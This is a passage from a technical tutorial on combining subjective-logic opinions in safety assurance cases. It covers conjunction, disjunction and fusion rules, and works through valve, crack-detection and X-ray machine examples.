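| 2 | (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) | (0.93, 0.02, 0.05) | 0.94 |
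| 5 | (0.77, 0.05, 0.18) | (0.86, 0.05, 0.10) | 0.86 |
| 10 | (0.60, 0.10, 0.31) | (0.74, 0.10, 0.17) | 0.74 |
| 20 | (0.36, 0.18, 0.46) | (0.54, 0.18, 0.27) | 0.54 |

For ten claims, the original rule gives a belief of 0.60, the same as the product of ten independent probabilities of 0.95. The opinion also divides the remaining 0.40 into disbelief (about a quarter) and uncertainty (the rest), so the project would gain more from further tests than from a redesign.

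The gap in belief between the two rules grows with the number of claims, from 0.03 for two claims to 0.14 for ten. Under the later rule, belief in ten claims almost equals the projected probability, because the combined base rate is so close to zero that the remaining uncertainty adds almost nothing to the projection.

Whether the fall from 0.95 to 0.60 reflects real doubt depends on what the ten claims are. If each one states that the designers have dealt with a different hazard, the plant could be unsafe in ten ways, and small doubts about each claim should add up to a larger doubt about the plant's safety. Writing the ten claims as one sentence would not remove any of the hazards.

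Suppose the ten claims describe ten parts of one shut-off system, and the evidence is 38 full drills, all successful. For the system as a whole, 38 successes and no failures give a belief of 0.95 at the usual prior weight. Each part also worked in all 38 drills, so each of the ten claims separately gets (0.95, 0, 0.05). Combining them gives a belief of only 0.60 under the original rule and 0.78 under the later one. All three figures come from the same drills, and 0.95 is the right one because the parts worked together every time. If engineers had instead tested each part 38 times on its own and never assembled the system, a much lower figure would be fair.

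The effect is harder to detect when the opinions come from judgement. If an expert gives about 0.95 to any claim that looks well supported, dividing the argument more finely lowers the belief in the top claim. With ten parts, the combined belief is only about 0.60. A combined belief of 0.95 would require a belief of about 0.995 in each part, and hardly anyone can feel the difference between 0.95 and 0.995.

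This gives authors an incentive to merge ten specific claims into one vague claim, which raises the calculated belief but is harder for a reviewer to check. Adding an overlooked hazard also lowers the figure. If the team deals with an eleventh hazard as well as it dealt with the other ten, belief falls from 0.60 to 0.57, although the argument is clearly better. The earlier figure was too high because the warrant should have included doubt about missing hazards but did not.

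Asking the expert for a direct opinion on the whole group of claims provides a check on the calculated one. A large difference shows that something is wrong, but not which opinion to trust. People tend to overestimate the chance that a long series of things will all go right, so the direct opinion may be the mistaken one. Where evidence exists for the whole group, as with the drills, it is better to form an opinion on the group directly than to divide the claim.

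### What independence means

Both rules multiply masses, which Jøsang states is valid only for independent claims. For example, "the detector works and the detector works" means the same as "the detector works", so the opinion should remain (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), but the original rule gives (0.64, 0.19, 0.17).

A claim can also enter a calculation twice in less obvious ways. Suppose a cooling system needs electrical power, which is available with probability 0.9, and at least one of two pumps, each of which works with probability 0.8. The chance that the system works is 0.9 × 0.96, or about 0.86. The system could also be described as "power and pump one, or power and pump two", which is logically equivalent. Treating those two branches as independent gives 0.92, which is higher than the probability of having power at all. Jøsang attributes such discrepancies to the repeated claim, which makes the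 branches partly dependent, and accepts only the version in which that claim appears once.

Herd and colleagues define two opinions as independent if the sources of evidence behind them do not overlap, which they distinguish from the statistical independence of random variables. This is a natural condition for fusion, where several sources inform an opinion about a single claim, but it is not sufficient for a conjunction. Two teams might test two valves at different sites with different equipment, so their evidence does not overlap. But if both valves need the same compressed-air supply, they will tend to fail together, and the probability that both work is not the product of the separate probabilities.

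For any pair of premises, an assessor therefore has to ask whether the same mistake in the evidence could affect both, and whether the same event in the world could make both false. The assessor cannot answer either question from the masses assigned to the premises.

### What remains without independence

Without independence, the assessor still knows the row and column totals of the nine-cell table, because these are the masses of the two original opinions, but the cells can take any values that fit those totals. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* uses the same idea for fusion, where Dempster's rule for combining belief functions corresponds to one way of filling in the cells.

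Belief that both the detector and the valve work lies between 0.4 and 0.6. This belief is the top left cell, which cannot exceed its column's total of 0.6. It cannot be below 0.4 because the other two rows have room for only 0.2 of that total. Disbelief is at least 0.3, the larger of the two separate disbeliefs, and at most 0.4, their sum.

The same reasoning works for any number of claims:

- Belief is at most the smallest of the separate beliefs. It is at least 1 minus the sum of the shortfalls, where a claim's shortfall is 1 minus its belief (or 0, if the sum exceeds 1).
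- Disbelief is at least the largest of the separate disbeliefs, and at most their sum (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1).

For ten claims at (0.95, 0.01, 0.04), the combined belief may be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95 and the combined disbelief anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10, though not every pairing of these values is possible. If all the doubts coincide, so that the claims are either all true or all false, the combined opinion can be (0.95, 0.01, 0.04), the same as for a single claim. If the doubts never overlap, it is (0.50, 0.10, 0.40). The original rule gives (0.60, 0.10, 0.31), which is much closer to this pessimistic result.

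The bounds, which Bloomfield and Rushby apply in a similar form to probabilities, also provide a test of the later rule. If the detector is certain to work and the valve is untested, belief that both work cannot exceed belief in the valve, which is 0. The later rule gives 0.33, so no dependence between the devices could justify that value as belief in the Dempster-Shafer sense.

Disbelief in the conjunction can exceed the upper limit when claims conflict. Suppose one claim is that the gas detector notices small leaks and another is that it rarely raises false alarms. An assessor may know that no setting achieves both, without knowing which claim is false at the current setting. This is evidence against the conjunction, but it counts as uncertainty about each claim. Jøsang points out that none of the nine products assigns mass specifically to "at least one of the two is false". If the ten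 claims could conflict in this way, disbelief in the conjunction could reach 0.30 instead of 0.10.

Dropping the assumption of independence makes little difference when the premises are strong enough. To reach a combined belief of 0.95 in ten claims, an assessor who assumes independence and uses the original rule needs a belief of 0.9949 in each, while one who makes no assumption about dependence needs 0.995. These beliefs require 389 and 398 successful trials per claim, with no failures. A project that aims for high confidence can therefore add up the claims' shortfalls from full belief and leave out the argument about independence. The assumption matters more when belief in each claim is 0.95, because it gives a combined belief of 0.60 when only 0.50 is guaranteed. It could also hide that the right answer is 0.95.

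### Ten claims tested on one dataset

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments often violate their assumption of independent evidence, for example when several performance measures rely on the same dataset or the same AI model. The safety argument for the machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in images might contain ten claims, one for each type of crack, all tested on one set of images and all with the opinion (0.95, 0.01, 0.04).

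Suppose the 0.04 of uncertainty comes from the same doubt in all ten claims, about whether the test images resemble those the tool will process in use. The original rule treats this as ten separate doubts and gives a combined uncertainty of 0.31. It is better to remove the doubt from the ten claims and count it once. If the images are representative, each claim has an opinion of about (0.99, 0.01, 0), and the ten together have (0.90, 0.10, 0). Discounting this by the 0.96 of belief that the images are representative gives (0.86, 0.10, 0.04).

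| Treatment of the doubt about the images | Opinion on all ten claims |
|---|---|
| Ten separate doubts | (0.60, 0.10, 0.31) |
| One shared doubt, counted once | (0.86, 0.10, 0.04) |
| Omitted from every claim | (0.90, 0.10, 0) |

Assuming independence made the assessment too pessimistic in this case. Shared evidence is still dangerous, because the mistake in the last row is easy to make. Ten good results on thousands of images look like strong evidence. An assessor who only counts images may therefore record almost no uncertainty about any of the claims, and no conjunction rule can restore doubt that is missing from all its inputs.

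Sharing a model can also move belief in the conjunction towards the lower end of its range. If engineers retrain the tool to find more hairline cracks, it may become worse at finding wide ones. Doubts about the two types then tend not to coincide, because an error that counts against one claim favours the other. An assessor who knows only that the ten claims share a model cannot tell whether the product is too high or too low. Herd and colleagues suggest representing shared sources of information explicitly but leave the method for future work. Until a method exists, the assessor can write a shared doubt as a separate claim, as in the middle row of the table, and use the bounds for any remaining dependence.

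## Alternative premises and several sources for one claim

A conclusion with two premises below it may need only one of them to be true. In the gas plant with a second valve upstream, for example, either that valve or the emergency valve can stop the gas on its own. "The emergency valve will close" and "the upstream valve will close" are different claims, and the conclusion depends on their disjunction. If two teams have each tested the emergency valve, their opinions concern a single claim, and combining them is called fusion.

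A GSN diagram can show both cases as a goal with two supports, but the results may be very different. For example, two opinions might be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). If they concern two valves, disjunction gives (0.82, 0.08, 0.10), so at least one valve will probably close. If they come from two teams that tested the same valve, fusion gives about (0.47, 0.47, 0.05), the same even split as for the two disagreeing inspectors. An assessor who applied disjunction to the two teams' opinions would hide most of the bad result, because disbelief would be 0.08 instead of about 0.47.

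Herd and colleagues separate the two structures by asking whether the premises concern the same claim. The structures are still easy to confuse. In their text, they treat one strategy in their example as fusion and another as disjunction, but they reverse the two in their summary table.

### Negation and disjunction

Negation turns an opinion about a claim into an opinion about its opposite. Belief and disbelief swap, uncertainty stays the same, and the base rate a becomes 1 − a. If the opinion that a valve will close is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the opinion that it will not close is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

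For a disjunction of two independent claims, Jøsang gives these formulas:

b = b₁ + b₂ − b₁·b₂

d = d₁·d₂

u = d₁·u₂ + u₁·d₂ + u₁·u₂

Disjunction uses the same nine products as conjunction but groups them differently. Every product that includes belief in at least one valve counts as belief, and only the product of the two disbeliefs counts as disbelief. With (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the emergency valve and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the upstream valve, disjunction gives (0.92, 0.03, 0.05), compared with (0.48, 0.37, 0.15) for conjunction.

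Disjunction can be computed from conjunction because "at least one valve will close" means the same as "the valves will not both fail". An assessor can therefore negate both opinions, which gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and combine them by conjunction. The opinion that both valves will fail is (0.03, 0.92, 0.05), and negating it gives (0.92, 0.03, 0.05) again.

The later multiplication rule also has a counterpart for disjunction, called co-multiplication, which Herd and colleagues use. The multiplication rule moves some uncertainty into belief, while co-multiplication moves some into disbelief, giving (0.92, 0.04, 0.04) here. Both versions of disjunction have a projected probability of about 0.95 if each valve has a base rate of 0.5.

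Default base rates are more dangerous in a disjunction than in a conjunction. Ten untested safeguards with base rates of 0.5 correctly have a combined opinion of (0, 0, 1), but their combined base rate is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999. The projected probability that at least one of them works is therefore also about 0.999. If a project's assessment uses only projected probabilities, listing enough untested safeguards could make almost any plant appear safe.

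Weak evidence also adds up quickly. If ten safeguards each have a belief of only 0.3, assuming they are independent gives a combined belief of 0.97. But safeguards in one plant often share a power supply, a maintenance team or a designer. If the two valves depend on the same compressed air, belief that at least one will close could be as low as 0.8, the larger of the two separate beliefs. When doubts coincide, assuming independence gives too little belief in a conjunction and too much in a disjunction.

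### Adding up the evidence for one claim

Cumulative fusion is for sources with separate evidence about the same claim. Jøsang originally called it the consensus operator and described its result as the opinion of an imaginary observer who had made all the observations. The calculation is easiest to follow in evidence counts. At a prior weight of W = 2, the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is equivalent to 16 successes and 2 failures, and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to 12 successes and 6 failures. Together they make 28 successes and 8 failures, which convert back to:

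b = 28/38 = 0.74

d = 8/38 = 0.21

u = 2/38 = 0.05

The prior weight enters only once, because the imaginary observer started from ignorance only once. The same result follows directly from the masses:

b = (b₁·u₂ + b₂·u₁)/κ

d = (d₁·u₂ + d₂·u₁)/κ

u = u₁·u₂/κ

where κ = u₁ + u₂ − u₁·u₂. W has cancelled out, but only because both sources used the same value. If one team used W = 2 and the other W = 10, the analyst should go back to the counts and add those.

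Cumulative fusion multiplies each source's belief by the other source's uncertainty, so the source with less uncertainty has more influence. A vacuous opinion has no influence. In the worked example of Herd and colleagues, one of the two supports for a goal is vacuous, and fusion returns the opinion on the other. The order in which an analyst fuses several sources does not affect the result.

The sources may also have different base rates. Jøsang averages them, giving more weight to the source with more observations, but says that this rests on technical considerations, not a statistical analysis. Assessors of the same claim would probably find it simpler to agree on a base rate before they start.

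Because cumulative fusion adds up evidence, an analyst can also undo it. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) derives the reverse operation, fission, by rearranging the fusion formulas. If the second team finds that its stopwatch was faulty, subtracting its 12 successes and 6 failures from the fused total leaves 16 and 2, so the opinion returns to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). This works only if the project has kept the separate opinions.

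### Counting a source twice

Suppose an analyst receives the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) from two people who have both read the same test report. Each opinion is equivalent to 16 successes and 2 failures. Cumulative fusion adds these to get 32 successes and 4 failures, giving the opinion (0.84, 0.11, 0.05). Uncertainty has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, even though there is no new evidence.

The analyst can't detect this mistake from the masses alone and has to know where the opinions came from. Two teams that ran separate trials and happened to get the same results would also submit identical opinions, and for them 0.05 would be correct.

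Double counting can also change whether belief or disbelief is larger. With one favourable report of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and one unfavourable report of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the fused belief and disbelief are equal. If the favourable report enters twice, the fused opinion is (0.61, 0.36, 0.04).

In his 2016 tutorial, Jøsang warns of a harder-to-notice version, in which two advisers pass on an opinion from the same hidden source. He recommends first combining the advisers' trust in that source, then using the source's opinion once. The difference this makes grows with the number of advisers. For example, ten reviewers might rely on one test report with the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Each has separate grounds for trusting the report and holds the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) about its reliability. Discounting the report's opinion by this trust gives every reviewer (0.72, 0.09, 0.19).

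| Method | Opinion about the valve |
|---|---|
| One reviewer's discounted opinion | (0.72, 0.09, 0.19) |
| Fuse all ten discounted opinions | (0.87, 0.11, 0.02) |
| Fuse the ten opinions about the report, then discount the report once | (0.79, 0.10, 0.11) |

Ten reviewers can make an assessor almost certain that the report is reliable, but their reviews add no trials to the 18 it contains. Under the correct method, belief therefore cannot exceed the report's own 0.8, whereas the incorrect method lets uncertainty keep falling towards zero as more reviewers sign.

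### When sources share their evidence

Averaging fusion is for observers who have assessed the same evidence and perhaps interpreted it differently. It averages the evidence counts instead of adding them. For the two standard opinions, the averages are 14 successes and 4 failures, so the result is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). As formulas:

b = (b₁·u₂ + b₂·u₁)/(u₁ + u₂)

d = (d₁·u₂ + d₂·u₁)/(u₁ + u₂)

u = 2·u₁·u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

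When both sources have the same uncertainty, as here, each mass is the ordinary average. Averaging an opinion with itself leaves it unchanged, so repeating a report doesn't affect the result if all the sources are copies of the same one.

Unlike cumulative fusion, averaging lets a vacuous opinion change the result. If the second reviewer reports (0, 0, 1), averaging halves the first reviewer's evidence, and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.73, 0.09, 0.18). This makes sense if the second reviewer studied the report and found nothing in it that bears on the valve, because that is a reason for doubt. If the second reviewer never opened the report, the analyst should leave that opinion out. Another option is weighted fusion, which weights each source's evidence by 1 − u, so that a vacuous opinion has no effect.

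Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, turns these differences into a procedure for choosing a rule, in which the analyst asks whether the rule should give any result when sources conflict totally, whether two identical opinions should reinforce each other, and whether a vacuous opinion should count. He also argues that a few plausible results do not justify a rule. For example, judging a relay swimming team by its slowest member may predict races quite well when all the swimmers are good, but it is still the wrong model. This is sound advice for safety cases, where an assessor might otherwise try several rules and keep the one that gives the answer they want.

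An analyst must also average all the sources at once. Van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, point out that fusing more than two sources is not well defined for every rule, because the result can depend on how the sources are grouped. Suppose a third reviewer of the same evidence reports (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), equivalent to 2 successes and 16 failures. Averaging all three opinions at once gives (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). Averaging the first two and then averaging that result with the third gives (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), because the third reviewer gets half the weight. The order of averaging alone determines whether belief exceeds disbelief in this example.

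Many real sources share some but not all of their evidence, so neither rule fits them exactly. Suppose two teams each report 16 successes and 2 failures, and 8 of the successes and 1 of the failures come from the same trials. There are then 24 distinct successes and 3 distinct failures, so the correct opinion is (0.83, 0.10, 0.07). Cumulative fusion would give an uncertainty of 0.05 instead of 0.07, and averaging would give 0.10. Where the counts exist, it is better to count each trial once than to use either rule. Expert judgements usually have no counts, and averaging is then the more cautious choice because it implies less evidence.

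### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule also applies to two sources for one claim. It uses the nine products once more. A product supports the claim if at least one source believes it and the other does not disbelieve it. Products of one source's belief and the other's disbelief are conflict, the mass that Smets keeps as contradiction. Their total is:

k = b₁·d₂ + d₁·b₂

The rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining masses by 1 − k:

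b = (b₁·b₂ + b₁·u₂ + u₁·b₂)/(1 − k)

d = (d₁·d₂ + d₁·u₂ + u₁·d₂)/(1 − k)

u = u₁·u₂/(1 − k)

For the standard pair, k is 0.30 and the result is (0.89, 0.10, 0.01). The belief is higher than either source reported.

| Rule | What the two opinions are | Result from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction | Opinions on different claims, either of which suffices | (0.92, 0.03, 0.05) | 0.95 |
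| Cumulative fusion | Separate evidence for one claim | (0.74, 0.21, 0.05) | 0.76 |
| Averaging fusion | Readings of the same evidence for one claim | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.75 |
| Dempster's rule | Separate evidence for one claim | (0.89, 0.10, 0.01) | 0.89 |

If both sources leave some uncertainty, Dempster's rule and cumulative fusion agree exactly when b₁·b₂ = 0 and d₁·d₂ = 0. This happens if one source is vacuous, or if one has only belief and the other only disbelief. The condition follows because κ, the divisor in cumulative fusion, equals 1 − k − b₁·b₂ − d₁·d₂. The rules therefore differ only in how strongly they reinforce belief or disbelief that both sources share.

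Jøsang compares Dempster's rule with cumulative fusion using two witnesses who both report (0.9, 0, 0.1). Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.99, and cumulative fusion gives 0.947. He considers cumulative fusion, his own rule, more correct if belief comes from counted evidence, and the arithmetic supports him. Each opinion is equivalent to 18 successes, so the witnesses together have 36, which gives a belief of 0.947. A belief of 0.99 would require 198.

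Some claims, however, concern a fixed fact rather than a rate of success. Suppose two independent inspections support the claim that a particular weld is sound. Starting from even odds, the first inspection alone would justify a probability of 0.8 and the second alone 0.6. Ordinary probability theory multiplies the odds, 4 to 1 and 3 to 2, to give 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. Dempster's rule gives the same answer when it combines the opinions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0.4, 0), whereas averaging gives only 0.70. Two independent signs that the weld is sound should make an assessor more confident than either one alone, so Dempster's rule is easier to justify here, while cumulative fusion suits claims such as "the valve will close next time", when the evidence is a record of trials.

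Dempster's rule is also risky, because multiplying the odds is justified only if the inspections can go wrong independently. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* notes that the rule assumes independent sources and proposes a more cautious one for when independence is doubtful. Combining (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) with itself by Dempster's rule gives about (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), so counting the same evidence twice overstates belief more than it does under cumulative fusion.

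Jøsang treats single facts separately. For an event that can happen only once, he thinks it makes little sense to hold both belief and disbelief, so he converts as much of both as possible into uncertainty without changing the projected probability. At a base rate of 0.5, the fused opinion (0.74, 0.21, 0.05) becomes (0.53, 0, 0.47). Van der Heijden and colleagues add that the analyst should fuse every source before converting the result. If the third reviewer's opinion (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) represents independent evidence and arrives after the conversion, the final projected probability is 0.24, compared with 0.55 if the analyst fuses all three opinions first. The conversion also hides the disagreement between sources, so a safety case should keep the original opinion next to the converted one.

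### Two certain sources that contradict each other

Suppose one inspector reports (1, 0, 0) about a valve and another reports (0, 1, 0). If the reports concerned two alternative valves, disjunction would give (1, 0, 0). For a single valve, both cumulative fusion and Dempster's rule require division by zero.

A tiny amount of uncertainty makes the calculation possible but does not make the answer meaningful, because the result depends on differences in uncertainty too small for any expert to judge reliably. If both inspectors have an uncertainty of 0.001, cumulative fusion gives a belief of 0.50. If the second inspector's uncertainty is 0.009 instead, belief rises to 0.90.

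Some versions of cumulative fusion have a special case for opinions without uncertainty. They treat each such opinion as infinite evidence, and an analyst who considers the sources equally strong takes the average, here (0.5, 0.5, 0). Van der Heijden and colleagues found that earlier published formulas could still divide by zero when combining two such opinions with a third that had some uncertainty. Their correction discards the third opinion. This is consistent, but in a safety case it would mean that evidence from a hundred careful trials could be ignored because two overconfident inspectors reported no uncertainty.

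With more than two possibilities, Dempster's rule can put all the belief mass on one that every source considers very unlikely. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one witness to a murder assigns a mass of 0.99 to Peter being the killer and 0.01 to Paul, and another assigns 0.99 to Mary and 0.01 to Paul. The rule rejects Peter and Mary, because each has a mass of zero from one witness, and assigns the whole mass to Paul. Jøsang attributes this more to the witnesses' certainty than to the rule. When he moves 0.01 of each witness's mass to uncertainty, Dempster's rule gives Peter and Mary 0.49 each and Paul 0.015, almost the same as cumulative fusion.

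Jøsang's remedy is to discount each source before fusing. If the assessor's belief in each inspector's reliability is 0.9, their reports become (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.9, 0.1), and both rules give (0.47, 0.47, 0.05). The 0.9 has to be based on something the assessor knows about the inspectors, such as how often their earlier reports were wrong. If the assessor picks it only to avoid dividing by zero, the result will again depend on an arbitrary number.

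## Carrying opinions through a whole argument tree

To assess a whole argument, an assessor applies the rules for single steps from the bottom of the tree to the top. Herd and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

1. Decide whether each step with several premises needs conjunction, disjunction or fusion.
2. Assign an opinion to each piece of evidence and two conditional opinions to each warrant.
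3. Calculate upward. A goal gets its opinion only after everything below it has one.
4. Vary the inputs, review the result and revise the argument.

They would repeat these stages until confidence in the top claim is satisfactory. This is risky because an assessor can also reach a satisfactory figure by adjusting the opinions without changing the system. It is safer to settle the classification and the warrants before calculating anything, and to record a reason for every later change.

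### The X-ray machine

Duan and colleagues work through a small argument about an X-ray machine of the kind used to scan airport passengers. The top claim is that the designers have eliminated all causes of overradiation (a dose above the standard amount). Its two subclaims are that the software operates as intended and that the timer interlock, a hardware safeguard, operates correctly.

The inputs are counts of doubts, taken from a method in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012). The method is based on Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. It writes confidence as a pair of numbers, doubts eliminated and doubts identified. The method does not reduce the pair like a fraction, because eliminating 8 of 10 doubts represents more work, and so more confidence, than eliminating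 4 of 5.

| Evidence | Subclaim | Doubts eliminated | Doubts remaining | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Software | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Testing | Software | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Fault tree | Interlock | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Testing | Interlock | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Without weights, Goodenough's method adds the counts of eliminated and remaining doubts up the tree. Software has 11 eliminated and 2 remaining, and the interlock has 5 and 12, so the top claim has 16 and 14. Duan and colleagues use each pair directly as the parameters of a beta distribution, so the top claim gets beta(16, 14), with a mean of 0.53.

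They object that simple addition treats all doubts as equally important. They weight both subclaims and evidence, from 0.5 for very low impact to 2 for very high impact. The software subclaim has a weight of 2 and the interlock a weight of 1. The top claim then has 43.5 of 61 doubts eliminated, and the mean rises to 0.71. The weights also double the apparent amount of evidence, since reviewers identified only 30 doubts.

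Duan and colleagues then propose a different reading, in which the machine has redundancy and overradiation occurs only if the software and the interlock both fail. They join the two branches with "or" and give the top claim the counts of the stronger branch, 11 eliminated and 2 remaining. The mean is now 0.85.

### The same counts under Jøsang's rules

Duan and colleagues do not apply Jøsang's rules for "and" and "or" to these counts. The table applies the original rules, with a base rate of 0.5 for each branch. At W = 2, the software opinion is (11/15, 2/15, 2/15), or about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), and the interlock opinion is about (0.26, 0.63, 0.11). Some rows do not sum to exactly 1 because of rounding.

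| How the branches support the top claim | Opinion on the top claim | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | (0.19, 0.68, 0.13) | 0.25 |
| Their counts are added | (0.50, 0.44, 0.06) | 0.53 |
| Only the stronger branch counts | (0.73, 0.13, 0.13) | 0.80 |
| Either is enough | (0.80, 0.08, 0.11) | 0.86 |

A project that required a belief of 0.7 would reject the machine under the first two readings and accept it under the others. The reviewers' work is the same in every row, so the difference comes from the choice of rule.

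The choice between "and" and "or" depends largely on the wording of the top claim. "The designers have eliminated all causes of overradiation" needs both branches to hold, because a faulty interlock would still be a cause. When Duan and colleagues redraw the argument with "or", they also change the top claim to "no overradiation", which one working safeguard can ensure. Both readings are defensible, but they are different claims, so a safety case should state which one is meant.

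Adding the counts is hard to defend at the top of this tree, because doubts about the interlock are not evidence about the software. It makes sense inside a branch, where verification and testing are both evidence about the same claim. In their earlier talk, Duan and Heimdahl combined the rules this way, using cumulative fusion inside each branch and a logical "or" above. The last row of the table uses those operators.

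The last row also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which would be wrong if, for example, both relied on the same clock. Without that assumption, belief in the "or" could be as low as 0.73 and disbelief as high as 0.13, which is the opinion on the software branch. Duan and colleagues call their choice of the stronger branch conservative, and in this sense it is, provided that "or" is the correct reading.

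The rule also affects which doubt the project should eliminate next. If both branches are needed, eliminating one more doubt about the interlock adds about 0.04 to belief in the top claim, while eliminating one about the software adds about 0.02. If either branch is enough, eliminating the software doubt adds about 0.05 and eliminating the interlock doubt adds about 0.01. If the project adds the counts instead, eliminating a doubt in either branch adds 0.03.

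Software can hide this choice from its users. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* explains how the modelling tool AutoFOCUS implements Duan's approach. For each goal at the bottom of the tree, the user enters the number of doubts ruled out and the total number of doubts. The tool calculates a weighted sum for the goals above and colours the figures from red to green. In the example, a main hazard has two hazard sub-goals, and the top goal shows 15 of 29 doubts ruled out. With equal weights, reviewers would get the same total by ruling out all 14 doubts about one hazard and only 1 of 15 about the other. The added counts give a belief of 0.48 at W = 2, but if both sub-goals are needed, belief should be only 0.05 with this uneven split.

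### Support as deduction, assumptions as conditions

The top claim of the X-ray argument also has a note stating that the team has identified all causes of overradiation. The note has no count, so it does not affect any of the results above. If the team missed a cause, even flawless software and a flawless interlock would not make the claim true.

Herd and colleagues give such statements an opinion. They treat every supporting link as a deduction, and every assumption as a condition on the goal it accompanies. If goal G1 has assumption A1, the evidence below G1 supports "G1, given A1". An assessor can pass this conditional claim upward, so that the top claim lists everything it depends on, or remove the condition by a further deduction with the assumption as the premise. In the second case, Herd and colleagues mark the assumption as consumed so that nobody discounts for it again higher up.

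The example has three pieces of evidence, Sn1 to Sn3. The top goal, G1, requires both G2 and G3. G4 and G5 independently support G2, while G6 and G7 describe alternative safety measures, either of which would satisfy G3. G5 is undeveloped, so the opinion on it is vacuous throughout.

Every supporting link has the same conditional opinions, (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premise is true and (0, 1, 0) if it is false. Herd and colleagues then try three sets of opinions on the evidence. If the opinions on all the evidence are vacuous, so are the opinions on all the goals. The table gives their results for the other two sets.

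| Element | How it gets its opinion | Partial confidence | Full confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sn1 | Input | (0.90, 0, 0.10) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Sn2 | Input | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Sn3 | Input | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (1, 0, 0) |
| G4 | Deduced from Sn1 | (0.86, 0, 0.14) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) |
| G2 | G4 and G5 fused, then deduction | (0.82, 0, 0.18) | (0.91, 0, 0.09) |
| G6 | Deduced from Sn2 | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) |
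| G7 | Deduced from Sn3 | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) |
| G3 | "G6 or G7", then deduction | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) |
| G1 | "G2 and G3", then deduction | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |

Belief falls along the path from Sn1. The warrant multiplies Sn1's belief of 0.90 by 0.95, giving 0.86 at G4. Fusion with the vacuous G5 changes nothing, and the next warrant reduces the belief to 0.82. The later conjunction rule combines this with the 0.85 for G3 to give about 0.78, and the last warrant reduces it to 0.74.

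In the full-confidence column, the evidence is perfect, but the top goal still has an uncertainty of 0.14, all of it from the warrants. A project that needed a belief of 0.9 could not reach it by further testing, and would have to strengthen the reasons why its evidence supports its claims. Longer paths lower the maximum belief further. With warrants of 0.95, perfect evidence five links below a goal can give that goal a belief of at most 0.77. An author can therefore raise the result by deleting intermediate goals, even ones that make the reasoning easier to check.

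Classifying a strategy wrongly can substantially change the opinion on the top goal. Herd and colleagues' summary table swaps the labels for strategies S2 and S3, and an assessor who followed it would fuse G6 and G7 instead of joining them by disjunction. Belief in the top goal would then fall from 0.74 to about 0.6, and disbelief would rise from 0.05 to about 0.22.

### Finding the inputs that matter

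Herd and colleagues vary the opinion on assumption A1 and recalculate the opinion on the top goal, G1. They test full belief, the mixed opinion (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and total disbelief, (0, 1, 0), which they mislabel "full uncertainty". They do not test a vacuous opinion, (0, 0, 1), which would represent an assumption that nobody has examined, probably the most common kind. If a false assumption refutes the goal, total disbelief in A1 gives total disbelief in G1, whereas a vacuous opinion on A1 gives G1 an uncertainty above 0.8.

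The same kind of test works for the other inputs. The next table starts from the partial-confidence evidence and changes one thing at a time. It uses the original rules for "and" and "or", because the beliefs they give do not depend on base rates. The starting belief is therefore 0.66, not 0.74.

| Change | Belief in G1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| Sn1 becomes vacuous | 0 |
| Sn2 becomes vacuous | 0.42 |
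| Sn3 becomes vacuous | 0.56 |
| All evidence becomes certain | 0.81 |
| All warrants become certain for true premises | 0.83 |
| A1 falls from full belief to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.39 |

Sn1 is the most important piece of evidence because G2 has no other support. Developing G5 could reduce this dependence. If G5 had the same opinion as G4, belief in the top goal would rise only from 0.66 to 0.71, but losing Sn1 would then reduce it to 0.66 instead of 0.

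Perfecting the warrants would raise belief about as much as perfecting the evidence, although projects usually spend far more on evidence. Doubt about the single assumption, A1, lowers belief by more than either improvement would raise it. An assessor with limited time should therefore start with A1, even though it may be only one sentence in the margin of the diagram.

### Where the warrant enters the calculation

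Yuan and colleagues (2017) use the same operators in their templates for one-to-one, conjunctive, disjunctive and alternative arguments. According to Herd and colleagues, the disjunctive and alternative templates apply deduction to each premise separately and then combine the results, by "or" or by fusion, which is the reverse of Herd's order.

If two alternative premises have the opinions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the conditional opinions are those from the example above, the original rule for "or" gives (0.90, 0.03, 0.07) in Yuan's order and (0.87, 0.03, 0.10) in Herd's. The difference is small in this example. It arises because Yuan's order treats the warrants as separate, so one can fail while the other holds, and doubt about them shrinks towards zero as alternatives are added. Herd's order uses a single warrant for the whole step, so belief can never exceed 0.95, however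 many alternatives there are.

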